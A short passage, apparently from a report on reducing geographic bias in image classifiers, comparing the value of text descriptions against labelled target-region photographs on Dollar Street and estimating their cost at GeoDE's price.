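| Location features | Coordinates, and labelled pictures from similar places | About 1 million extra parameters in a model of 428 million |

Buettner and colleagues also compared descriptions with labelled photographs from the target regions. On Dollar Street, their method did better with 16 European pictures per category and the descriptions than ordinary training did with 12 target-region pictures per category. Without the descriptions, the European pictures could beat only eight target-region pictures per category. The descriptions were therefore worth roughly four labelled photographs per category, or 380 in total, which would cost about $410 at GeoDE's price. Descriptions are useful when nobody can take photographs in the target country, but where somebody can, a few hundred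 dollars might buy a similar improvement.
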